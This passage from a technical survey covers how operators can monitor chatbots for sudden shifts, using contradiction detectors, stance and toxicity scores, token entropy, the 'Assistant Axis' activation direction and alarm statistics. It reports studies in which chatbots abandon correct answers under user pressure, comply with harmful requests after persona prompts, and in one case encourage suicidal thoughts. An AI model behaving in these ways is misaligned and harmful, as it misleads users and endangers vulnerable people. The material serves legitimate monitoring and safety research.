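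Comparing a reply directly with an earlier turn requires one judgement instead of two, and the earlier turn supplies the stance target. Natural language inference (NLI) suits this task better than it suits scoring coherence, which is what Dziri and colleagues used it for.

The standard dataset, DECODE, comes from Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They asked crowdworkers to continue a conversation so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said before, and collected 17,713 examples. They also gathered real contradictions by chatbots, such as one that claimed to be a stay-at-home mother and then said it had no children yet. Their best detector pairs the new reply *r* with each earlier turn *u*ᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest probability:

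*c*(*r*) = maxᵢ *P*(*r* contradicts *u*ᵢ).

Nie and colleagues compared this with a classifier that processed the whole conversation as one text. The whole-text classifier was slightly more accurate on the crowdworkers' conversations (96.9% against 93.2%) but much less accurate on the chatbots' contradictions (70.0% against 84.7%). When the researchers removed the contradictions by deleting the turns that the last message contradicted, the whole-text classifier still flagged a contradiction about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize patterns typical of crowdworkers' contradictions instead of checking whether the messages conflicted.

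Half the conversations in those tests contained a contradiction. Nie and colleagues also ran the pairwise detector on complete chats with chatbots, where 381 of 8,933 turns were contradictory. It caught 74% of them, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 10.5%. Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely as a conversation gets longer. If each comparison independently had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 2.5% after five earlier turns and 9.5% after twenty.

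Comparing claims in pairs can also miss contradictions that are clear from the full conversation. "My brother lives out of town" and "My brother lives in the city" are compatible if the speaker has two brothers. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested this on 250 conversations with a contradiction and 250 without. The conversations came from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024), a dataset built partly to train detectors that discard bad candidate replies. GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions when it compared separate claims without seeing the conversation, and 86% when it had the full conversation.

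GPT-5 did better still when it read the conversation and gave a verdict, with 87% recall and a false positive rate of 8%. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to check every reply with little compute, found 94% of the contradictions the same way, but it also flagged about 87% of the normal conversations. VISTA's method of splitting each turn into claims and verifying them one by one took between ten seconds and three minutes per conversation, which is too slow for a user waiting for an answer.

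Contradictions are so rare that even an 8% false positive rate is a problem. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had five people look for contradictions in 1,080 turns of meetings and debates, some real and some written by GPT-4.1. Each person found six on average. At that rate, only about 6% of the alarms from a detector as accurate as GPT-5 would be correct. The annotators' counts for individual conversations correlated only weakly with one another (0.21) and hardly at all with those of a language model doing the same task (0.04). Both correlations are very uncertain because there were so few cases.

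A check against earlier turns would have missed ChatGPT's miscount of the e's in "seventeen", because both halves of the contradiction were in the same reply. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a Chinese dataset, CDConv, that treats contradiction within a sentence as a separate type from contradicting the history and confusing the two speakers' roles. A monitor can cover the "seventeen" case by also comparing the sentences of a reply with one another, though this requires more comparisons.

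Nie and colleagues also used their detector to choose between candidate replies. The chatbot BlenderBot generated 40 versions of a reply, and the detector helped pick one that did not look contradictory. Contradictions fell from 29% to 1% as counted by the detector, but only from 32% to 26% as counted by people. The selection had favoured replies whose contradictions the detector missed, so an operator who regenerates flagged replies needs a measure other than the detector to tell whether they have improved.

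### Reversals under pressure

Chatbots often abandon a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns, choosing a new tactic each time. In 100 conversations the user assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in another 100 the user assumed that a stereotype was true. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse when the chatbot stated the user's belief as a general truth.

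| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2 to 8% of conversations in which the chatbot did not give the correct answer in the first place. Few real users are as persistent or inventive as the adaptive user. When a fixed script of objections was used instead, DeepSeek's rate within five turns was 20% rather than 50%.

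To follow each conversation, a language model scored every reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). This is a finer version of the stance label, and Tang and colleagues derive two warning rules from it. One detects a sharp drop,

max(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₂) − *s*ₜ ≥ 2,

and the other detects two consecutive scores of 1 or less. The scores 4, 4, 1 trigger the sharp-drop rule at once. A slide of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 never does, although the other rule catches it at the end, so the pair roughly separates an abrupt shift from drift. On a sample of 100 replies, the scoring model and a human agreed about whether the chatbot had collapsed in 88% of cases. However, the scoring model had the correct answer in front of it. A monitor would usually have only the chatbot's first answer to compare with, and that may be wrong.

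A monitor that can read the chatbot's reasoning could also check the reply against it. In 76 of DeepSeek's 92 collapses over false facts, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek collapsed on turn 12 after reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. This check would help less with Claude Sonnet 5, whose reasoning contained the correct fact in only half of the collapses that could be examined.

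A chatbot should reverse its answer when the user is right, so a simple count of reversals mixes corrections with mistakes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without a single line of objection from the user, about 760,000 times across eleven models. Some of the questions were arithmetic, so each reversal on those either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a correct one. When the user politely asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points.

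The two models also differed in how they reversed. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and under most of the objections 85 to 94% of its replies with visible working ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 usually showed no working, and 98% of its replies without working reversed. A monitor could therefore treat a reversal without working as more suspicious. It would have to look for the intermediate numbers themselves, because Haiku 4.5 once announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong answer. Replies to disagreements about history or morals may not contain such working.

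### Hostility towards the user

Missing a shift to hostility could do the most harm, because a hostile reply can hurt someone in a crisis, while a reversed opinion misleads the user. The usual measure of hostility is a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which a classifier is trained to assign using people's ratings of comments. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, popularized a definition of toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion.

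A toxicity score does not identify the target of an insult. "This function is a disgusting mess" and "You are a disgusting mess" may get similar scores, but only the second attacks the user. A monitor can check whether "you" is the subject or object of the insulting phrase. It must also count commands such as "Get lost" and "Please die", which address the user without the word "you". These rules would wrongly flag some fiction and quotation, such as a villain telling the hero "You are nothing" in a story the user requested. A stance classifier with "the user" as its target could in principle distinguish such lines from attacks on the user, provided that its input includes the user's request.

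The change in toxicity is the new reply's score minus the average score of the model's earlier replies. The example below uses invented scores to test whether this change adds anything to the toxicity score alone. The absolute rule flags a reply that scores at least 0.5, and the change rule flags one that scores at least 0.25 above the earlier average.

| New reply | Earlier average | New score | Change | Absolute rule | Change rule |
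|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Death wish after polite homework help | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Flags | Flags |
| Snide remark after polite help with code | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Misses | Flags |
| Villain's first speech in a story | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.73 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Villain's fifth speech | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | False alarm | Passes |
| Real insult after four such speeches | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Flags | Misses |

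Measuring the change adds nothing for a message like Gemini's, because a polite assistant's earlier replies score close to zero. The change therefore almost equals the score itself, and both rules rank the replies in the same order. Lowering the absolute threshold to 0.3 would also catch the snide remark, so that example doesn't favor the change rule. Subtracting earlier scores matters only when they are already high. In that case, it prevents repeated false alarms about the villain but also misses the real insult. The change rule would also miss hostility that builds up in small steps.

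A real test would compare the two rules' recall on replies labelled by people, with both rules set to the same false positive rate. For the reasons above, the gain would probably be small in ordinary conversations and come mostly from fiction, quotation and other text that is toxic by request. A safer design keeps a high absolute threshold in every conversation and uses the earlier turns only to decide milder cases.

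### Changes of stance that the conversation calls for

Some reasons for a change are explicit enough for software to find. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model to turn each message into simple facts, such as "brand, has slogan, *Fueling your day*". Fixed rules then compare new facts with old ones to detect negations, opposites and mismatched numbers. In the paper's example, the user asks to change a coffee brand's slogan to "Relax and unwind". The request marks the old slogan as out of date, so the program leaves it out of the comparison and does not flag the change.

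That works when the user says "change" or "instead". A user who points out an error gives no such signal, so the monitor has to distinguish objections that contain a reason from those that only apply pressure. *SWAY* (2026) separates the two experimentally by varying how certain the user sounds while keeping the facts the same, so any change in the answer must come from pressure. Real users combine reasons and pressure, as in "I'm a nurse, and I'm telling you the dose is wrong."

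Blocking every reversal would avoid this judgement but make the chatbot stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods meant to stop models yielding without evidence often also made them less willing to accept real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look far better. But when a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was correct in half of the tests.

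Refusals need an exception too, since declining to explain how to make a poison goes against the user's request. If a monitor blocked the refusal and had the chatbot generate another reply, that reply might contain the recipe. The monitor should therefore check whether the latest request is dangerous before it scores the change of stance.

Hostility towards the user is easier to assess in this respect, because very little in a conversation can justify it. New evidence, a correction or a dangerous request may justify disagreement or refusal, but not an insult. The main exceptions are when the user asks for insults, for example by requesting a comic roast or a rude character to argue with, but even these requests do not justify telling the user to die.

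## Warning signs in token probabilities and activations

Anyone with a transcript can measure coherence, register and stance. The company that runs a chatbot also has access to the probability of each token at sampling and to the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce those probabilities. Both exist before a word reaches the screen, so a monitor could use them even when the chatbot displays its reply as it writes.

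### Surprisal and entropy during generation

A monitor can also compute surprisal during generation, from the probability that the chatbot itself gave to the token it drew. Entropy describes the whole set of probabilities before the draw:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log₂ *P*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It equals the average surprisal to expect from the draw.

A token is most suspicious when its surprisal is far above the entropy of the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only four tokens can follow "The museum is shut on". "Mondays" has a probability of 0.97, and the other three, one of them a Thai character, have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.24 bits. Drawing "Mondays" gives a surprisal of 0.04 bits, and drawing the Thai character gives 6.64. If four tokens each had a probability of 0.25, as four colours might after "My favourite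 colour is", the entropy and the surprisal of any draw would both be 2 bits. One suspicious token is weak evidence of a shift, because a token with a probability of 1% should come up once in every hundred such draws. A run of them is much less likely by chance.

This works if the error occurs when the token is sampled. If the probabilities themselves are wrong, as they were on Anthropic's misconfigured servers, the monitor may not detect the error. If an error like that gave the Thai character a probability of 0.97, its recorded surprisal would be 0.04 bits, the same as for the right word.

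A second model on separate hardware would not share the error. It can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one. The clearest check would use another copy of the same model. The two copies should give nearly the same probability to every token, so a large gap would point to a fault. But if the model produces an insult without any fault, both copies will give it similar probabilities and the comparison would miss it. A fluent insult may also have low probability only at the start, since each hostile phrase makes the next one easier to predict.

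### Resetting a conversation when entropy jumps

In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) used entropy to decide when a chatbot had lost track of a conversation. Their program averages the entropy over all the tokens of a reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If it has risen by more than a set threshold, the program does three things:

1. It has the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
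2. It gives that prompt to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the conversation.
3. It continues from the new prompt and the new reply.

The tests covered five models and five kinds of task, such as writing code or database queries, with the instructions revealed a piece at a time. Models usually do worse this way than when they get all the instructions in one message. GPT-4o's success rate on database queries was 91.7% with one message and 42.3% with pieces, but resetting raised the latter to 95.7%. Resets raised average performance across all models and tasks by 56.6%. The figures without resets came from an earlier study by other researchers, so some of the difference could be due to how the two groups ran their tests.

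Resets might help regardless of when they happen, so Khalid and colleagues also tried them at random and at fixed intervals, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On database queries, entropy-guided resets raised accuracy by 40 percentage points and fixed ones by 26, but the entropy rule triggered 96 resets and the fixed rule only 44. The result for a task that required calls to other software is more convincing, because the entropy rule used fewer resets than either alternative and raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed resets and 4.5 for random ones. So the timing of resets does seem to matter somewhat.

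All of these results measure success at the task, not the share of entropy jumps that came with a bad reply, which an operator would need to know before blocking anything. Entropy could rise without any fault when a user asks for a poem after an arithmetic problem. Averaging over the whole reply also hides a short breakdown. If 380 tokens of a reply have an entropy of 0.5 bits and 20 garbled ones have 6 bits, the average rises only to about 0.78. An average over the latest 20 tokens would rise from 0.5 to 6.

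Outside developers see fewer token probabilities than OpenAI, which has the full list at each step. OpenAI's interface gave Khalid and colleagues only the 20 most probable tokens, which made their entropy estimates less reliable, particularly for short replies.

### The Assistant Axis

Activations can carry information that is not obvious from the text. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to detect harmful content. Takmaz and colleagues, whose Dutch stories showed how reused words can mask incoherence, also trained probes on language models' activations and found that the activations contain information about whether a story is coherent.

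In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to register and stance, namely how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They studied three models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found the direction in four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
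2. The model answered 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also answered them as its normal self.
3. Another language model judged how fully each reply was in character, and the researchers dropped replies that did not express the role.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, then subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the normal assistant.

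The result is a vector, **v**, that points from "playing a character" towards "being the assistant". A separate analysis supports this reading. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the normal assistant was close to the consultants' end.

To place a reply on the axis, a program averages the reply's activations into a single list **h** and computes the dot product **h** · **v**, which is *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … . Suppose each list had two numbers instead of thousands, and **v** = (0.6, 0.8). A reply with **h** = (5, 10) would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A reply with **h** = (5, 0) would score 3, which places it further from the assistant end of the axis.

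Shifting a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues shifted them away from the assistant end, Qwen claimed to have years of work experience and to have been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Shifts towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

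To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had three other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual position in conversations about coding or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

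Those curves are averages over many conversations, so a sudden jump in a single conversation would hardly show. In another result, an embedding of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Since the position depends mainly on what the user has just written, a monitor could predict it from that message and flag a reply that landed far from the prediction. It would pass a requested poem in a pirate's voice, because the request predicts the departure, but flag an unexpected departure in the middle of homework help. The regression shows that such a prediction is possible, but not how many faults the monitor would catch.

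Distance from the assistant is associated with harmful replies but is not itself harmful. In another experiment, a model played one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further its first reply lay from the assistant, the more often it complied. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in compliance. The demon role complied more than the angel role, although both lay about equally far from the assistant.

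#### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried preventing the drift, with a method they call activation capping. Whenever the dot product falls below a floor τ, the program adds just enough of **v** to bring it back:

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0),

with **v** scaled to length 1. If τ is 4, the reply with **h** = (5, 0) and a score of 3 becomes (5.6, 0.8), which scores 4. A reply that scores 11 stays as it is. The correction applies to every token, at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80.

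Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a character to extract harmful answers. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. Without capping, such prompts had worked 65 to 89% of the time, so roughly 26 to 35% would still work with it. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same kinds of test, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

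The floor that worked best for capping would be far too high as an alarm threshold. It was about equal to the average position of a normal assistant reply, so roughly half of all normal replies would fall below it. This is acceptable for capping because it nudges a reply slightly and lets it continue. A monitor that withholds replies would need a much lower threshold, so it would miss milder departures.

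### A formula for when a chatbot turns bad

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University could use a formula to predict when a chatbot would "go rogue". Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* dates their paper in the journal *Patterns* to 8 October. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models from three companies, and future phones could use it to display a warning light.

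The idea goes back to *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), which treats a chatbot as a single attention unit. Attention is the step in which a language model averages the vectors for earlier tokens, giving more weight to those most similar to the latest one. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extends the formula to larger models by treating all their layers as one effective unit. It also replaces whole phrases with single vectors, with **A** for the prompt, **B** for good output and **D** for bad output. At each step, the model outputs whichever of **B** and **D** has the larger dot product with the weighted average.

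At the start the average is just **A**, so the reply is bad immediately if **A** · **D** > **A** · **B**. Otherwise the model produces **B**, which joins the average and pulls it towards good output. That pull can still end badly if **B** happens to favour **D** over itself. Leaving out a scaling constant, bad output wins after

*n*\* = [(**A** · **B** − **A** · **D**) / (**B** · **D** − **B** · **B**)] × exp(**A** · **B** − **B** · **B**)

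good steps, rounded up. With invented dot products of **A** · **B** = 0.5, **A** · **D** = 0.3, **B** · **B** = 0.6 and **B** · **D** = 0.7, this gives 2 × exp(−0.1) ≈ 1.8, so the model produces two good phrases and then a bad one. In a longer conversation, every earlier message adds its own term to the top of the fraction, which is how previous questions can bring the turn forward or delay it.

A delayed turn requires **B** · **D** to be larger than **B** · **B**, which is possible only if the vector **D** is longer than **B**. Real models rescale their vectors before each attention step, which removes much of the difference in length. Johnson and Huo argue that this shifts the turning point but does not eliminate it. They checked this on one complete layer with attention weights close to the simple model's and other weights chosen at random, so the check does not establish how trained weights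 behave. The derivation in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) makes similarly strong simplifications, omitting information about word order and replacing the model's learned transformations with ones that change nothing.

#### The formula's predictive record

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports a test of a formula that predicts whether a model's bad output will come immediately or after a delay. The test used seven language models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-12B (12 billion), none of which had been further trained to act as an assistant. Each model received three prompts: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 if two cases close to the boundary between the two outcomes are excluded.

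A rule that always predicts "immediately" is a fairer baseline than the coin toss Johnson and Huo use, because most of these models went wrong immediately. On the 18 cases from the six smaller models, that rule was right 13 times and the formula 16 times. A lead of three cases is weak evidence that the formula is better. Even if the formula was right every time the two disagreed, there would be only three such cases, and chance alone would favour it in all three one time in eight.

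Part of the agreement is also built in, because *Competition for attention* counts output as bad once the text so far has a larger dot product with **D** than with **B**, and the formula uses the same inequality to predict an immediate turn. In a better check, Claude and a person labeled 704 generated sentences by their meaning. In 16 of 18 cases, the labels agreed with the dot products on whether bad output was present. Both disagreements involved denials such as "The Earth is not flat", which share most of their words with the false claim. A monitor built on the formula could therefore flag a chatbot for correcting a misconception.

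The evidence from real chatbots is more indirect. For commercial models, Johnson and Huo rely on a campaign group's reports of harmful replies and argue that their patterns are compatible with the formula. They could not compute the formula because the companies do not publish the activations. Their largest test covers 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, and uses message labels instead of activations. The odds of a bad turn rose with the share of earlier content that was bad (an odds ratio of 4.7) and after a bad message from the user (2.7), while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. These results are useful evidence about drift, but in a homework conversation with nothing bad in it, both predictors would have indicated a low risk until Gemini's last message.

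The formula takes little compute, adding only a few dot products per token, but someone has to write the phrases that define **B** and **D** for each subject. These tests used six phrases for **B** and six for **D**. Writing them is feasible for a bank's assistant but impractical for everything a general chatbot might discuss, unless **D** covers a single fault such as abuse of the user.

### Internal signals compared with text measures

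| Signal | What the monitor needs | Added computation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script check | The reply and the expected language | Almost none | Direct tests on single replies |
| Contradiction or breakdown classifier | The conversation and the reply | A pass through another model | Direct tests on single replies, with many false alarms |
| The chatbot's own entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Better task results after resets (Khalid and colleagues) |
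| Position on the Assistant Axis | Activations | One dot product per token | Drift over up to 15 turns, and compliance on the next turn (Lu and colleagues) |
| Tipping formula | Activations and example phrases | A few dot products per token | 21 cases on models without assistant training (Johnson and Huo) |

Monitoring the internal signals adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already done the heavy computation to generate its reply. Setup takes more work because an operator has to find the Assistant Axis again for each new model by generating hundreds of thousands of replies. A toxicity classifier, by contrast, works on text from any model. A company that rents access to a closed model usually cannot obtain its activations.

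Text measures have better evidence than internal signals for detecting a single abrupt turn, although their false positive rates are often high. Studies of internal signals mostly followed gradual change or measured something other than detection. Operators could gather some of the missing evidence from conversations they already hold. They can run the stored text of a hostile reply through the same model to recompute its probabilities and activations, then compare these with the values for normal replies to similar messages. This would not work for a serving fault, because a repaired server would no longer produce the faulty values.

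## Turning scores into alarms

The monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, whether a score comes from the text of a reply or from the activations behind it. The simplest rule uses only the current turn's score. Rules that add up evidence over several turns are better at detecting drift, but they can let a single bad reply through.

### A threshold on one turn's score

An operator can set the threshold *t* without any examples of abrupt shifts. The monitor scores a large number of normal replies, and the operator picks the value that only a tolerable share of them reach. With 10,000 normal replies and a tolerated false positive rate of 0.1%, *t* is the tenth-highest score.

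Even a low rate per reply adds up over a conversation. At 0.1% per reply, about 2% of normal 20-turn conversations would contain a false alarm if errors were independent. To control the rate per conversation directly, the operator can record the highest score in each normal conversation and set the threshold from those. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule of this kind. If *k* of *n* normal conversations contain a score at or above *t*, the threshold is acceptable when

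(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerated share of normal conversations with a false alarm. The added ones allow for the chance that the sample was unusually quiet. With 999 conversations and ε = 1%, up to nine may contain a false alarm. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies.

This guarantee holds on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so a particular operator's false alarm rate can exceed α. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee, that the rate will be at or below α with probability 1 − δ. It requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) normal conversations. For 95% confidence, that is 299 conversations if α is 1% and 2,995 if α is 0.1%. A large chatbot company collects that many within seconds, but a small firm's booking assistant might need months.

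Both guarantees assume that the sampled conversations resemble later ones. Later conversations may differ because companies update their models and users adapt to the replies they get (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). An operator should therefore set the threshold again after every model update.

### Running totals and moving averages

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that dates from 1954. It starts by converting each score to a standard score *z*, with normal replies as the reference. It then keeps a running total,

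*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with *S*₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. Subtracting *k* on every turn makes the total fall while scores are normal. The floor at zero prevents a long run of good replies from building up credit that would hide later trouble.

An exponentially weighted moving average applies the formula for the moving style baseline to the score itself:

*m*ₜ = λ*z*ₜ + (1 − λ)*m*ₜ₋₁, with *m*₀ = 0.

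According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, the alarm limit settles at *L*√(λ / (2 − λ)), where *L* is usually about 3. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 3, the limit is 1. With λ = 1, the average is the latest score, so the rule becomes a single-turn threshold.

The invented series below contains one very high score on turn 4 and a smaller, lasting rise from turn 8. The single-turn rule has a threshold of 3, and CUSUM uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

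| Turn | Standard score *z* | CUSUM total *S* | Moving average *m* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4.0 (alarm) | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) | 1.12 (alarm) |

Only the single-turn rule catches the abrupt shift on turn 4, and it misses the lasting rise because no later score reaches 3. CUSUM and the moving average both catch the rise on its fourth turn. Both would also catch a large enough abrupt shift. If they start from zero, a single score has to exceed 5.5 to trigger CUSUM and 5 to trigger the moving average. A reply wishing the user dead after polite homework help might score that high, but a snide remark probably would not.

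A plain average over a long window is even worse at detecting abrupt shifts. Averaging over 20 turns shrinks a one-turn jump to a twentieth of its size, so the jump of 4 on turn 4 would move the average by only 0.2. If turns are independent, averaging reduces the random variation by a factor of only √20 ≈ 4.5, so the jump falls from 4 standard deviations to about 0.9, which is easy to mistake for chance. A lasting rise of 1.5, however, becomes easier to detect, because it stands 6.7 standard deviations above normal once it fills the window.

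Change-detection theory supports the same division of labour. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains that, for lasting changes, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, provided that the scores are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. With normally distributed scores and *k* = 0.5, which suits a rise of one standard deviation, the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ turns and the average delay is about 2*h* turns. For *h* = 5, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 148 turns, and the average delay is about 10.

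A monitor that holds back replies can't wait 10 turns to raise an alarm. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) study rules for which an alarm counts only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change. When only the first changed observation counts, they confirm Moustakides's earlier result that the best possible rule uses the current observation alone, applying a constant threshold to the ratio of its likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. When two or more observations are allowed, the best rule also uses recent ones. The proof assumes that observations are independent. If the likelihood ratio rises with the monitor's score, a threshold on the score is equivalent to one on the ratio.

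### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false positive rate keeps that rate only if it runs once. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied how to detect a change in a language model that grades another model's replies. A common method, which repeats a 5% test on a sliding window every time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

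Sequential tests avoid this problem. One kind works like a series of bets against the conversation being normal. The monitor starts with *M*₀ = 1 and updates it after each turn,

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + *b*(*x*ₜ − μ)],

where *x*ₜ is a score between 0 and 1, μ is its normal average and *b* is a stake fixed before the score is known. In a normal conversation these bets are fair, so *M* has no tendency to grow. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. In the same way, a monitor that raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α has at most a probability α of ever doing so in a normal conversation, however long it lasts. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls such a monitor α-valid.

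Suppose that μ = 0.1, *b* = 2 and α = 5%, so the alarm is raised when *M* reaches 20. If every score is 0.6, *M* doubles each turn and reaches 32 on the fifth. But a single score of 1, the highest possible, raises it only from 1 to 2.8. *M* also shrinks whenever a score is below μ, so it can be far below 1 when a shift begins. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds on CUSUM to handle changes that begin late, without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution.

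Sadhuka and colleagues use a different *M*, which is the probability of seeing the scores so far if the attempt fails, divided by the probability of seeing them if it succeeds. This *M* can jump on a single turn, but estimating it requires labelled failures as well as successes, and operators have few labelled examples of abrupt shifts.

The evidence on whether sequential tests beat plain thresholds is mixed. Across six datasets and three AI agents, Sadhuka and colleagues found that their test caught more failures than a threshold on the raw score and caught them earlier. Schirmer and colleagues compared the same test with a single threshold and found their performance comparable. On wrong solutions to mathematics problems, the threshold usually raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

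The quality of the score made a larger difference in their experiments. Recall on harmful replies was close to 100% with a classifier trained for the dataset. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it stayed below 80% on a set of multi-turn conversations. On the mathematics problems, a separate checking model gave over 90% recall when the false alarm rate was about 30%, while the writing model's own token probabilities gave about 50%. These studies evaluated whole conversations or solutions, so they did not measure whether the alarm came on the first bad turn.

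### Şenol's 100-turn dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) contains the most detailed test of such rules on long conversations. Şenol first gave three models 48 mathematics problems one piece at a time, with or without the model's own earlier replies in the context. Including the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's smaller drop was not statistically significant.

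The main study used dialogues of 100 turns. On each turn, a simulated user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question that depended on everything reported so far. A program calculated the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues, 12 with constant difficulty ("stationary") and 18 with scheduled changes in difficulty. Each dialogue ran once with its full history and once with a correct summary of the current state instead.

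With the full history, all three models began with an accuracy of about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but averaged only about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards. With the summary, their accuracy over those later turns was 0.65 to 0.71. Şenol also tracked three measures that need no correct answer. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same turn give the same answer, and stability is how similar their wording is. Coherence here means only that consecutive steps within a reply do not contradict each other, which is much narrower than fitting the conversation. GPT-4o-mini's averages with the full history were:

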